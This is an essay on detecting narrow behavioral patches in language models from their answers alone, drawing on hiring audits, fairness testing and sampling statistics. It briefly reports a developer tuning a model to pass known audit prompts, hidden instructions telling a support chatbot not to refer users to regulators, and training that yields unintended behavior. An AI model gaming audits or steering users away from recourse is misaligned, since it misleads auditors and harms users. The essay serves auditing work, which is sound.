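# Detecting narrow behavioral patches in language models from their answers alone

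## What a narrow patch is and what an outsider can observe

A narrow patch is a change that a developer makes to a language model's behavior on one topic or a small set of prompts, through further training after the model's main training. A patched model may refuse requests on that topic, add a caveat to its answers, or give a fixed response. The developer can know whether it made such a change, but nearly everyone else can only send prompts and read the answers. It is unclear how much they can learn that way.

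Suppose that two invented parcel carriers, Ostrey and Pellam, are about the same size and have similar records of late deliveries. A user asks a chat model for a short paragraph criticizing Pellam's lateness and gets one. The same request about Ostrey also produces a critical paragraph, but it ends with an unrequested statement that many customers are happy with Ostrey's service. The developer may have trained the model to protect Ostrey, but the statement could have several other causes, and the answer would look the same whichever one produced it.

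### How a chat model comes to answer as it does

Developers first train a model to predict words in a very large amount of general text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct words are already in it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. Even at this stage, a model can learn a habit about a single company. If most newspaper stories about Ostrey's late parcels ended with a reassuring line from Ostrey's press office, a model trained on them may tend to end its own paragraphs about the delays the same way.

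After this initial training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into a chat model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, sorts them mainly into the two families named in its title. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The scores are often based on human preferences. In the procedure that *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a separate reward model on them, and then use the reward model to guide the chat model's training.

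A developer can create a patch with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To get the Ostrey sentence by fine-tuning, it could write a few hundred requests for criticism of Ostrey, add some reassurance to each answer and train on the result. With reinforcement learning, it could give a higher score to any critical answer about Ostrey that contained a kind word. Fine-tuning on one task was the normal way to use a pretrained model before today's chat models existed, and *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports gains of up to 20 percent over models trained only on the task's own data.

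Two more layers act while the model is in use, without changing its weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the company running the service, places before the user's message. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the Claude apps start every conversation with one that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. A filter is software outside the model that blocks, replaces or reroutes certain prompts or answers. An operator could produce the Ostrey sentence with a one-line instruction in the system prompt, or with a filter that swaps in a milder paragraph whenever the company's name and the word "late" occur together.

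### What an outsider can see of this

An outsider can observe very little directly. Developers of commercial chat models seldom publish their post-training data. Few open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come with copies saved at each stage of post-training, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to learning what the stages do. One exception is OLMo, which is available at four points: before any post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after a further round of training on people's preferences, and after instruction tuning. An outsider could use a series like this to look for the stage at which the Ostrey sentence first appeared.

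System prompts are partly public. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in only some of the chats without web search. It does not publish the versions used in other chats, including those with web search. Its prompt updates also do not apply to the API, the interface programmers use to send prompts to the model. So a reader who searches the published text for Ostrey and finds nothing has ruled out only one of several prompts.

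Filters are harder still. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access is the ability to send prompts and read answers, without seeing weights, internal activity or training data.
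- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its words.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and allows the auditor to fine-tune it.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, documentation, source code, the developer's own test results.

The user with a suspicion about Ostrey has only black-box access. Research tests called black-box can provide more access than that. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a software agent with black-box access had to state what a model's fine-tuning was for, but it could send a limited number of queries to the versions from before and after the fine-tuning. An ordinary user can usually query only the later version.

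*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access to a trained model. The paper calls this the weakest form of access, but says it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It argues that, unlike in an audit of a firm's hiring practices, auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

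Any guarantee applies only to the version of the model that the auditor queried. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues note in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers fine-tune deployed models for new tasks and refresh them periodically. Answers collected in March may therefore describe a model that nobody uses in June. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If the developer did this by further training, the change would itself be a narrow patch, with the auditor's prompts as its topic.

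### What counts as a patch and what only resembles one

The definition requires a change to the weights, made in post-training and aimed at the topic, meaning that the developer chose the training data or the scoring in order to change behavior there. It does not require a separate training run. The Ostrey examples could be a small part of a much larger mixture, and the mixture may affect how easily someone with access to the internals can detect the patch. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post about research models, describes a model that researchers trained only on false facts. The model's internal activity carried traces of those facts even before anyone asked a relevant question. When the researchers mixed in generic data, the facts appeared less salient.

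A general policy covers more cases than a patch. If the developer had trained the model to add a balancing sentence whenever it criticizes any company, the model would add one for Pellam too. The best-known published policy of this kind is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganized it around five values. The difference between a policy and a patch is a matter of degree, and a tester can mistake one for the other. For example, a rule about all companies with a pending lawsuit would look exactly like an Ostrey patch to a tester who compared Ostrey, which is in court, with Pellam, which is not.

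Instructions can closely imitate a patch, and a real case from October 2026 resembled the invented one. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reported that WhatsApp's help pages contained text that never appeared on readers' screens. Saltman writes for Redact, a privacy software vendor, which read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless. One instructed AI systems not to recommend contacting any regulator when users could not delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. Another instructed them not to discuss privacy law once a user had mentioned lawyers or courts, even if the user brought the law up.

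WhatsApp told WIRED that these were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it did not want the chatbot to offer legal advice. A tester who saw only the chatbot's answers might have noticed that it never mentioned regulators, and could easily have attributed this to training. WhatsApp's account implies that the cause was an instruction, though it was in help pages rather than a typical system prompt. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, asked how long the orders had been live, which a tester could not have learned from new answers either.

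A filter is easier to tell apart from a patch in principle, because switching it off removes the Ostrey sentence and leaves the model unchanged, but only the operator can do that.

Side effects of training are the hardest to distinguish from a patch because they too are in the weights. Suppose the developer trained its model to avoid unsupported accusations against businesses in general, and the model became especially cautious about Ostrey because its initial training text contained so many disputed stories about the company. The model would then produce the same sentence as a patched one, even though the developer never targeted Ostrey. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with its policy, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently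 in new situations. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, describes unwanted behaviors caused by training that appear only in specific circumstances, so standard tests often miss them and users find them after release.

A patch isn't necessarily sinister. Perhaps an earlier version of the model kept repeating a false story that Ostrey's drivers stole parcels, and the developer trained in a correction that was a little too broad. A developer may also disclose what it did. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behavior, for instance through system messages or because of local law. The model's answers mainly help show whether a patch exists, which is a separate question from whether anyone should object to it.

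### Three signs in the answers

The most basic sign that could lead an outsider to suspect a patch is an asymmetry, which is a repeatable difference between the answers to a matched pair of prompts. The prompts in a matched pair differ only in the feature under test, which here is the carrier's name.

Another is an unrequested hedge, such as a caveat, disclaimer or opposing view. The Ostrey sentence is one. Hedges are common in chat models and most have nothing to do with patches, so a published policy is a useful baseline. In one example from OpenAI's policy, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model violates the policy if it first raises ethical questions about starting such a company. If a model under that policy moralizes about one tobacco company and writes plans for the others without comment, the policy does not explain the difference well. A patch may not be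 the cause either, since OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the policy.

The remaining sign is a refusal to remove the hedge. The user asks the model to delete only the sentence about satisfied customers, and the model declines or returns the paragraph with the same reassurance reworded. OpenAI distinguishes defaults from hard rules. A default is the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference, and it should give way to an explicit request. Users and developers cannot override a hard rule. A hedge that survives a direct request to delete it therefore behaves more like a rule than a habit of style. An outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the rule is in the weights or in a system prompt.

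Finding no unusual answers is only weak evidence that a model has no patch. Casper and colleagues observe that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on their own guesses about which prompts matter. If a patch acts only when a user mentions Ostrey's pension fund, a tester who asks about parcels will miss it.

### From the signs to a patch

Getting from the extra sentence to the claim that the developer patched the model on Ostrey takes four premises.

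1. The difference is repeatable. This fails if the sentence turned up by chance, since a chat model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
2. The prompts differ only in topic. This fails if Ostrey and Pellam are unlike in some other way that matters, such as a lawsuit or a better reputation.
3. The cause lies in the trained weights. This fails if a system prompt, some other hidden instruction or a filter produced the sentence.
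4. The developer aimed the training at that topic. This fails if the sentence is a side effect of broader training, or a habit left over from the initial text.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 percent sure of all four together (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Establishing only some of them can still be useful. A tester who has established repeatability and a fair comparison knows that the service treats criticism of Ostrey differently from criticism of Pellam, which may be all that a customer or a journalist needs. With the premise about weights, the tester can also attribute the difference to the model itself rather than to the software around it.

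The premise about aim is different because it concerns what the developer was trying to do. A single line in a training log could settle it, but prompts and answers can only make one explanation of the developer's purpose more or less likely than others.

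## Matched prompts: lessons from hiring audits and fairness testing

Anyone who claims that a developer patched its model on Ostrey has to show that the compared prompts differ only in topic. Economists who study hiring have worked on a very similar problem for decades. Employers know things about applicants that researchers do not, so when survey data show a gap between Black and white workers with similar schooling, the cause could be discrimination or something the survey didn't measure. Economists got around this problem by using fictitious applicants.

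### Two résumés and one difference

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh.

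The researchers took first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people do not associate with Black men.

Résumés with white names got a callback 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 percent. At those rates, an applicant with a white name would need to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a white name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience.

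Randomly assigning the names makes this a causal result. The same résumé sometimes went out under a Black name and sometimes under a white one, so a good school or a gap in employment was equally likely to appear under either, and only the names differed systematically.

A tester with black-box access can match prompts more closely than the researchers could match résumés. An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice, so the researchers had to compare similar résumés across many employers. A chat model normally has no record of the other prompt if the tester opens a new conversation each time, so the tester can send the same request twice and change only the name from Ostrey to Pellam.

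One pair of prompts is still not enough, as some older hiring studies show. These audits sent trained actors to job interviews in pairs, one Black and one white, matched on things like age, height and dress. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reprints results from three cities, and in Denver the results differed greatly between pairs. In one pair, the white actor alone got the job in 5 of 18 audits and the Black actor alone in none. In another, the Black actor alone got it in 10 of 53 audits and the white actor alone in none. Perhaps one actor in each pair interviewed better. A single wording of the request about late parcels could also have quirks, so a tester should use many wordings and preferably more than two carriers.

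Most individual comparisons also show no difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers treated the white and Black names equally for 88 percent of the advertisements, usually because they called nobody back. About 8.4 percent of employers favored the white names and 3.5 percent favored the Black names. So a user who tries the Ostrey request once and sees no difference has learned little.

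### From an average gap to particular employers

An average gap across a labor market doesn't identify the firms responsible. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, tried to identify them. A tester who suspects that a model has patches but doesn't know on which topics has a similar task, with topics in place of firms and prompts in place of job openings.

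Researchers sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. At each company they aimed for 125 entry-level jobs, with four pairs of applications per job. Each job was in a different county, to average over the habits of individual managers. Employers contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names. The gap varied between firms with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

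Kline and colleagues set out to identify particular firms while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the firms they flagged, to 5 percent. They flagged 23 firms, of which at least 22 should be real cases. This required nearly 800 applications per firm, and they took the short list as a sign of how hard it is to estimate one firm's bias. Prompts are much cheaper than job applications, but there are far more possible topics to test than there are large employers.

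Their results on gender show that an average can hide opposite biases. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms, because some firms favored men and others favored women. A tester who averaged results over a hundred topics could similarly miss patches that made a model unusually protective on some topics and unusually harsh on others.

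A firm's average can also hide differences between its jobs. Kline and colleagues calculated that at least 20 percent of the jobs at the 23 flagged firms discriminated against Black names. That bound is consistent with many jobs having no gap. Likewise, a patch on Ostrey might change answers to requests for criticism but not answers to requests for tracking advice.

The experiment did not show why a firm had a gap. Kline and colleagues say the cause could be official hiring practice or the implicit biases of decision-makers. A tester who finds that Ostrey stands out among fifty carriers would not know why either.

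### A gap without discrimination

Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. A fair employer can produce a gap between two groups of applicants even if the groups are equal on average in every way.

Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose total quality reaches a fixed bar. Part of that quality is on the résumé, and the researcher has made that part equal for the two groups. The employer has to judge the rest, which the résumé doesn't show, from experience. Now suppose this unseen part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them.

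Even when an employer holds everyone to the same bar, the group whose unseen quality varies more does better with weak résumés and worse with strong ones. An applicant with a weak résumé needs unseen quality far above average to reach the bar, and more people in the more varied group have it. An applicant with a strong résumé falls short only if their unseen quality is unusually poor, which is also more common in that group.

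The effect can be large. Heckman plots a case in which the variance of the unseen part is 1 in one group and 2.25 in the other. With normal distributions, the callback rates come out as follows:

| Quality shown on the résumé | Less varied group | More varied group |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% |

A researcher who sent only weak résumés would conclude that the employer favored the more varied group, and one who sent only strong résumés would conclude the opposite. The same effect can also hide real discrimination by offsetting it. Heckman adds that researchers rarely report how good their résumés were compared with those of real applicants.

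This could also happen with a chat model, since adding a hedge is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the model hedges when a criticism seems harsh enough, and Ostrey has had both glowing and terrible press while Pellam's has been uniformly dull. Across many wordings, the model's reactions to Ostrey might vary more without being more protective on average. The model would then hedge more often for Ostrey when requests are mild, and more often for Pellam when they are harsh.

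Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to separate the two explanations. His method needs résumés of different quality. In slightly simplified notation, the callback probabilities are:

- White applicants: Φ(βx − c)
- Black applicants: Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ)

Here x is the quality shown on the résumé, β is how much that quality counts, and c is the threshold. γ is the effect of being Black on the score, which is negative if employers discriminate. σ is the spread of unseen quality among Black applicants relative to the spread among white applicants. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, converts a score into a probability.

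If every résumé has the same quality, the data contain only two callback rates, and many combinations of γ and σ fit them. If quality varies, the researcher can also estimate how strongly it raises callbacks in each group. This slope is β for white applicants and β/σ for Black applicants. Dividing the first slope by the second gives σ, and γ can then be calculated from the callback rates.

The method assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups. If they discount a degree only when a Black applicant holds it, the estimate of σ is wrong. Neumark offers a partial check for résumés that vary in several qualifications. If the assumption holds, the ratio of the two groups' slopes should be the same for every qualification.

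Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent both stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. The ordinary estimate was that a Black name lowered the chance of a callback by 3 percentage points. After he separated out the effect of unequal spread, the estimated penalty rose to between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the specification. These estimates are imprecise, and only the largest is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. When he kept only the qualifications that mattered more for white applicants, all four estimates were significant and lay between 7.7 and 9 points. The objection therefore doesn't explain away the penalty found in this experiment, though it makes the size of the penalty less certain.

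The correction weakened the findings of some other studies. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich counted more than 80 such experiments since 2000, but only ten had the data the correction requires. All ten had originally reported discrimination. The four housing studies still found discrimination after the correction. In the six labor market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

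A tester can apply the remedy from the start by varying how harsh the requests are, from a complaint about one late birthday card to an accusation that Ostrey ruins small businesses. The range should include requests that rarely draw a hedge and requests that usually do. Unequal spread is a good explanation if Ostrey gets more hedges at one end of the range and fewer at the other, but a poor one on its own if Ostrey gets more hedges throughout.

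### What else a name brings with it

Because a résumé experiment assigns names at random, it can show that the name caused the gap, but not which of the name's associations mattered. Distinctively Black names may also suggest a poorer background. Bertrand and Mullainathan found some basis for this worry in birth records, where 91.7 percent of mothers who gave their daughters the white names used in the study had finished high school, compared with 61 percent for the Black names.

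They tested whether employers were reacting to class by checking whether, within each group of names, applicants got more callbacks when mothers of children with that name were better educated. The relationship between mothers' education and callbacks was slightly negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. Applicants named Kenya and Latonya got callbacks at nearly the same rate, 8.7 and 9.1 percent, although 70 percent of the mothers of Kenyas had finished high school and only 31 percent of the mothers of Latonyas had.

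The test is not very powerful, because each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. Employers may also be unaware of such differences between names. Kline and colleagues also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex in a much larger sample. This makes the class explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Neumark points out that US employers may not act on assumptions about the average member of a racial group, so a hiring gap based on such assumptions still counts as discrimination. But someone looking for a patch has to know what caused a gap, because it may come from an association left over from the initial training text, which is not a patch.

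Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give a general account of the problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Political scientists often show people two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail, such as whether a country is "a democracy" or "not a democracy". But readers who learn that a country is a democracy also become more likely to think it is in Europe. The comparison isolates the effect of democracy only if both versions leave readers with the same beliefs about all other background facts, a condition Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. Only 14 percent of the scenario experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the issue.

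They recommend placebo tests, which check for differences where there should be none. In the democracy experiment, a researcher can ask readers where they think the country is. A tester can similarly ask the model, in separate conversations, how large Ostrey and Pellam are and whether customers have sued them. If the answers differ, the prompts bring up different associations, even though they differ by only one word. Matching answers are less conclusive, since a model's statements about a company may not include every association that affects its behavior.

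### The same test in software

Software testers use a similar design. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, an open-source tool that generates tests for discrimination in software. Its causal measure of discrimination asks how often a change to a protected characteristic alone, such as the race of a loan applicant, changes the program's output. The criterion for a fair program is:

f(x) = f(x′)

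where x is an input, x′ is the same input with only the protected characteristic changed, and f gives the output. Comparing approval rates between groups is a weaker test. A program could approve half of all men and half of all women and still reverse its decision on many individual applications when the applicant's sex changed. The paper reports that discrimination was common in software, even where fairness had been an explicit design goal.

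Counterfactual token fairness applies the idea to programs that score text, such as a detector of abusive comments. The tester replaces one identity term with another and checks that the score moves by no more than a small tolerance, ε:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

The tolerance makes this version more useful for chat models, whose answers vary in wording between attempts. A tester can let f be the share of answers that contain an unrequested hedge, and decide how large a gap between Ostrey and Pellam would matter.

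Both criteria fit within a broader technique called metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester checks whether the answers to related inputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that measures the straight-line distance between two towns should give the same result when the towns are entered in reverse order. Nobody can specify the one correct paragraph about Ostrey's lateness, but a tester can reasonably expect the paragraph about Pellam to be similar in tone.

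That expectation holds only if the swapped term is irrelevant to the right answer. A medical chatbot that gave men and women identical advice about prostate screening would pass the test and be wrong. The tester has to decide beforehand which differences are justified, and the formulas do not help with that decision.

### Pairs that no wording can equalize

Suppose a tester asks for a paragraph attacking the honesty of each of two politicians, one with a fraud conviction and the other with no known scandals. The model writes the first paragraph without comment and adds to the second that it knows of no evidence of dishonesty. The prompts differ only in the name, but the model is right to answer them differently. It would be more suspicious if the model hedged about the convicted politician and not about the other.

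The tester could look for two politicians with similar records, or put the same facts in both prompts and ask the model to use only those. Dafoe and colleagues tested the second approach on human readers. Specifying a detail made readers' beliefs about that detail and closely related ones more equal, but not their beliefs about other things. Telling readers to treat the scenario as abstract didn't work. If the politicians are famous, invented facts may also contradict what the model has learned. And a model may hedge about a false accusation against any real person.

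They propose writing a chance event into the scenario, so that the detail under test no longer suggests anything about the rest. This tended to make all background beliefs more equal, though they say it raises other issues. A tester might adapt it by telling the model that a lottery decided which politician's name went into a practice speech. If the model was hedging because of the politician's record, it might then hedge less, while a patch tied to the name might still act. This is only a guess about how models would respond.

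Massacres are even harder to match. Suppose two took place in the same decade and had similar death tolls. Hundreds of survivors of one have published accounts, and historians have argued over the details for years. The other is known from a few letters and one short official report. If a model gives a firm death toll for the first and hedges about the second, the difference in evidence could explain it. Because the model has seen so little text about the second, its answers about it might also vary more between attempts, which is the unequal spread that Heckman and Siegelman warned about.

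Thin evidence is a good reason to hedge, so if the model hedges about the well-documented massacre but not the obscure one, the difference needs another explanation. A patch might be the cause, but the better-known event might also be more politically disputed, and the model might have learned its caution from that dispute.

### A fictional version and a control request

When a model treats Ostrey and Pellam differently, the pair alone does not show which of them is the exception. A third version of the prompt, about an invented carrier called Tandrel, can help. For example, the model might add a hedge to 40 percent of its paragraphs about Ostrey's lateness and 10 percent of those about Pellam's. If the figure for Tandrel is 12 percent, Ostrey is the exception. If it is 38 percent, the model normally hedges about carriers, and the question is why it hedges so rarely about Pellam.

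*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a fictional place in this way, alongside China and other foreign countries. The fictional version also shows how much of an effect comes from naming any place or company.

A fictional carrier has no delivery record, lawyers or customers, so including one does not make Ostrey and Pellam any more alike. The model can also hedge because the carrier is fictional, for example by saying it has no information about the company. A tester should count those hedges separately. Trying several invented names also helps, because one that sounds Scottish or expensive may carry associations.

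The tester can then add a control request, about the same companies but on a subject that the suspected patch should not cover. For Ostrey, this might be a paragraph criticizing the company's logo. If the model is simply more cautious about Ostrey in general, it should hedge more about Ostrey's logo as well. Subtracting the gap on the control request from the gap on the main request gives the difference-in-differences:

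| Request | Hedges about Ostrey | Hedges about Pellam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticize the late deliveries | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Criticize the logo | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | 20 points |

In this invented example, 10 of the 30 points could reflect general caution about Ostrey. The other 20 are specific to late deliveries.

Those 20 points are good evidence of a patch only if the gap would have been the same on both requests without a patch. That could easily be false. If Ostrey had sued a newspaper over a story about late parcels, a model might have learned to be careful about that subject. The tester can try several control requests, including some about other disputed subjects, and see whether the result depends on which one is used.

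The answer can also depend on whether we compare rates by their difference or their ratio. Suppose the rates for the logo had been 8 percent for Ostrey and 2 percent for Pellam. The difference-in-differences would be 24 points, but the model would have hedged four times as often about Ostrey on both requests, so the ratios would show nothing specific to late deliveries. Choosing control requests that draw hedges about as often as the main request makes this disagreement less likely.

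A control request that is too close to the patch can hide it. If the developer had trained the model to reassure readers whenever Ostrey came up, the gap might be 30 points for the logo too, and the difference-in-differences would be zero. The tester would see the patch only by checking the separate rows, where Ostrey would stand out from both Pellam and Tandrel.

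## Telling a real difference from chance

Careful matching doesn't help if the difference between two answers is due to chance. In March 2022, the economist Gary Smith saw answers from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, improve over a few weeks and sometimes overnight. He wrongly inferred that workers were correcting them by hand, and someone looking for a patch could easily make the same mistake.

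### The claim that workers corrected GPT-3

In January 2022, Smith published some of GPT-3's worst answers. He had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and the answers contradicted each other. On March 18 he asked twice more and got the same sensible answer both times. When he asked why Trump's tweets should correlate with temperatures in Pyongyang, he got eight silly answers in January and the same sensible answer every time in March.

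Other answers changed within a day. On March 18, GPT-3 answered that whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat depends on the situation. On March 19, it recommended the match. Smith's *The AI Illusion* (Mind Matters, 2022) lists seven questions whose answers improved between those two days. Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label training data. He thought GPT-3 might have trained on his questions, which would have been a narrow patch, but found it more likely that the contractors had written in good answers. As confirmation, he reported that GPT-3 still gave an evasive answer on March 19 to a slightly different question, whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire.

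The statistician Andrew Gelman publicized the claim on his blog. An OpenAI spokesperson then told a reporter that the company did not hire people to edit the model's answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken.

A follow-up article, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022), relied on even weaker evidence. Its author asked GPT-3 whether an AI or humans were answering, got the reply that humans were, and believed it. Later in the same conversation, GPT-3 also generated statements that it was not human and had lied. A language model can produce plausible text about itself whether or not the text is true, so such replies are very weak evidence of who is answering.

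### Luck or a new model

Random sampling could explain the changed answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software normally draws one at random using those probabilities. When readers reran the campfire question several times in a row, some answers recommended the match and others accepted either the match or the bat.

Smith's choice of questions made this problem worse. He looked for questions that GPT-3 answered badly on March 18 and asked them again the next day. Even if nothing had changed, the second answers would probably have looked better on average, just as students chosen because they did badly on one exam tend to do better on the next.

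Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of repeats grows. Suppose GPT-3 had been equally likely to give the evasive answer and the good one on both days. If Smith had asked twice each day, the chance of getting two evasive answers and then two good ones would have been 1 in 16. With five tries a day, the chance of five evasive answers and then five good ones would have been 1 in 1,024. Smith later said that he had asked repeatedly and the answers hadn't varied within either day, but he didn't say how many times he had asked. If it was more than a few, luck alone is a poor explanation for the overnight change.

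A change of model explains more. In late January, between Smith's two rounds of tests, OpenAI switched its default to InstructGPT, a set of models that were better at following instructions (Tech Brew, *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI’s answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation*, 2022). OpenAI then released a newer version, text-davinci-002, trained on additional data from as late as June 2021 (OpenAI, *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*). By April, text-davinci-002 was the default on the company's page for trying out its models.

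One reader ran Smith's questions on text-davinci-002 and the version before it, with randomness turned off. The older version's answers resembled those Smith got on March 18, and the newer version's resembled those from March 19. Smith had probably used a different version each day without knowing it, though nobody confirmed this. The difference he saw would then have been real and repeatable, but not the result of a patch aimed at his questions.

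### Testing similar questions

A correction tied to one exact question should fail on similar questions. One forum user tested this with Smith's question about whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk. GPT-3 kept giving the same firm no that Smith had received on March 19, even at the most random setting. The user then varied the question:

- With sour cream in place of sour milk, the answer was still a firm no.
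- With wine and sour cream, GPT-3 answered that it depended on personal preference.
- When the user asked whether to add sour milk to grape juice to improve the taste, GPT-3 answered that this was unnecessary but could make a refreshing drink.

The user concluded that people had supplied the good answer, because it didn't carry over to very similar questions. But GPT-3 also gave the good answer to the sour cream variant, which an exact stored reply would not explain. The other failures show that GPT-3's good answers were brittle, but they could have been brittle on every subject. A better test would also have made small changes to an unpublished question that GPT-3 answered well. If those changes broke the answer just as often, the grape juice result would not be evidence of a correction.

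Scott Alexander made a similar check in *My Bet*, a blog post about whether larger models would overcome the failures of smaller ones. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 the questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to expose mistakes in GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. By his grading, it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strict he was, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 questions. For each question, he also tried a conceptually similar one to check that OpenAI hadn't added the right answer by hand. He concluded that it hadn't, though he did not list the similar questions.

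Success on similar questions is good evidence against a stored answer but weaker evidence against a patch, because developers usually want training to carry over to similar prompts. If OpenAI had trained the model on a thousand questions like Marcus's, it could have passed Alexander's check too. To tell such a patch apart from general improvement, Alexander would have needed questions of a different kind that the old model also got wrong.

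Smith and Alexander happened to ask two of the same questions. One was how to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. In Smith's test, GPT-3 suggested serving dinner in the dining room instead, and in Alexander's it suggested removing the table's legs. Both answers make sense, but we would expect them to match if a worker had typed in a standard reply. However, the two men may have used different versions of GPT-3.

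### How many answers a comparison needs

To find out whether a model really adds more hedges for one carrier than the other, a tester has to estimate two rates. The number of answers needed for each carrier is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true hedge rates for Ostrey and Pellam. The other two values set the acceptable risk of error. With z₁ = 1.96, the test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, which statisticians call the 5 percent significance level. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which they call 80 percent power. The formula gives these numbers:

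| Hedge rate for Pellam | Hedge rate for Ostrey | Answers needed per carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |

Smaller gaps take more answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of answers needed if the variability of the rates stayed the same. Control requests also increase the number. In the earlier example of late deliveries and logos, a tester needs 29 answers per carrier to detect the 30-point gap on late deliveries. To detect the 20-point difference-in-differences, the tester needs about 109 answers for each of the four combinations of carrier and request, or 436 in total.

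The formula assumes that the estimated rates roughly follow a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 answers, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The problem is most obvious when a tester sees no hedges at all. If there are none in 20 answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the true rate must be zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from zero to about 16 percent.

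Most services that sell access to models have offered a temperature setting, which controls how strongly the software favors the most probable words. Setting it to zero removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable word. This was useful for identifying which version Smith had used, but it is a bad way to measure a hedge rate. A model that hedges 40 percent of the time about Ostrey and 10 percent about Pellam might never hedge about either at temperature zero, so the difference would disappear. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also warns that lowering the temperature can increase the variation between questions, and gives an example in which it triples the smallest achievable variance.

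### New answers and new wordings

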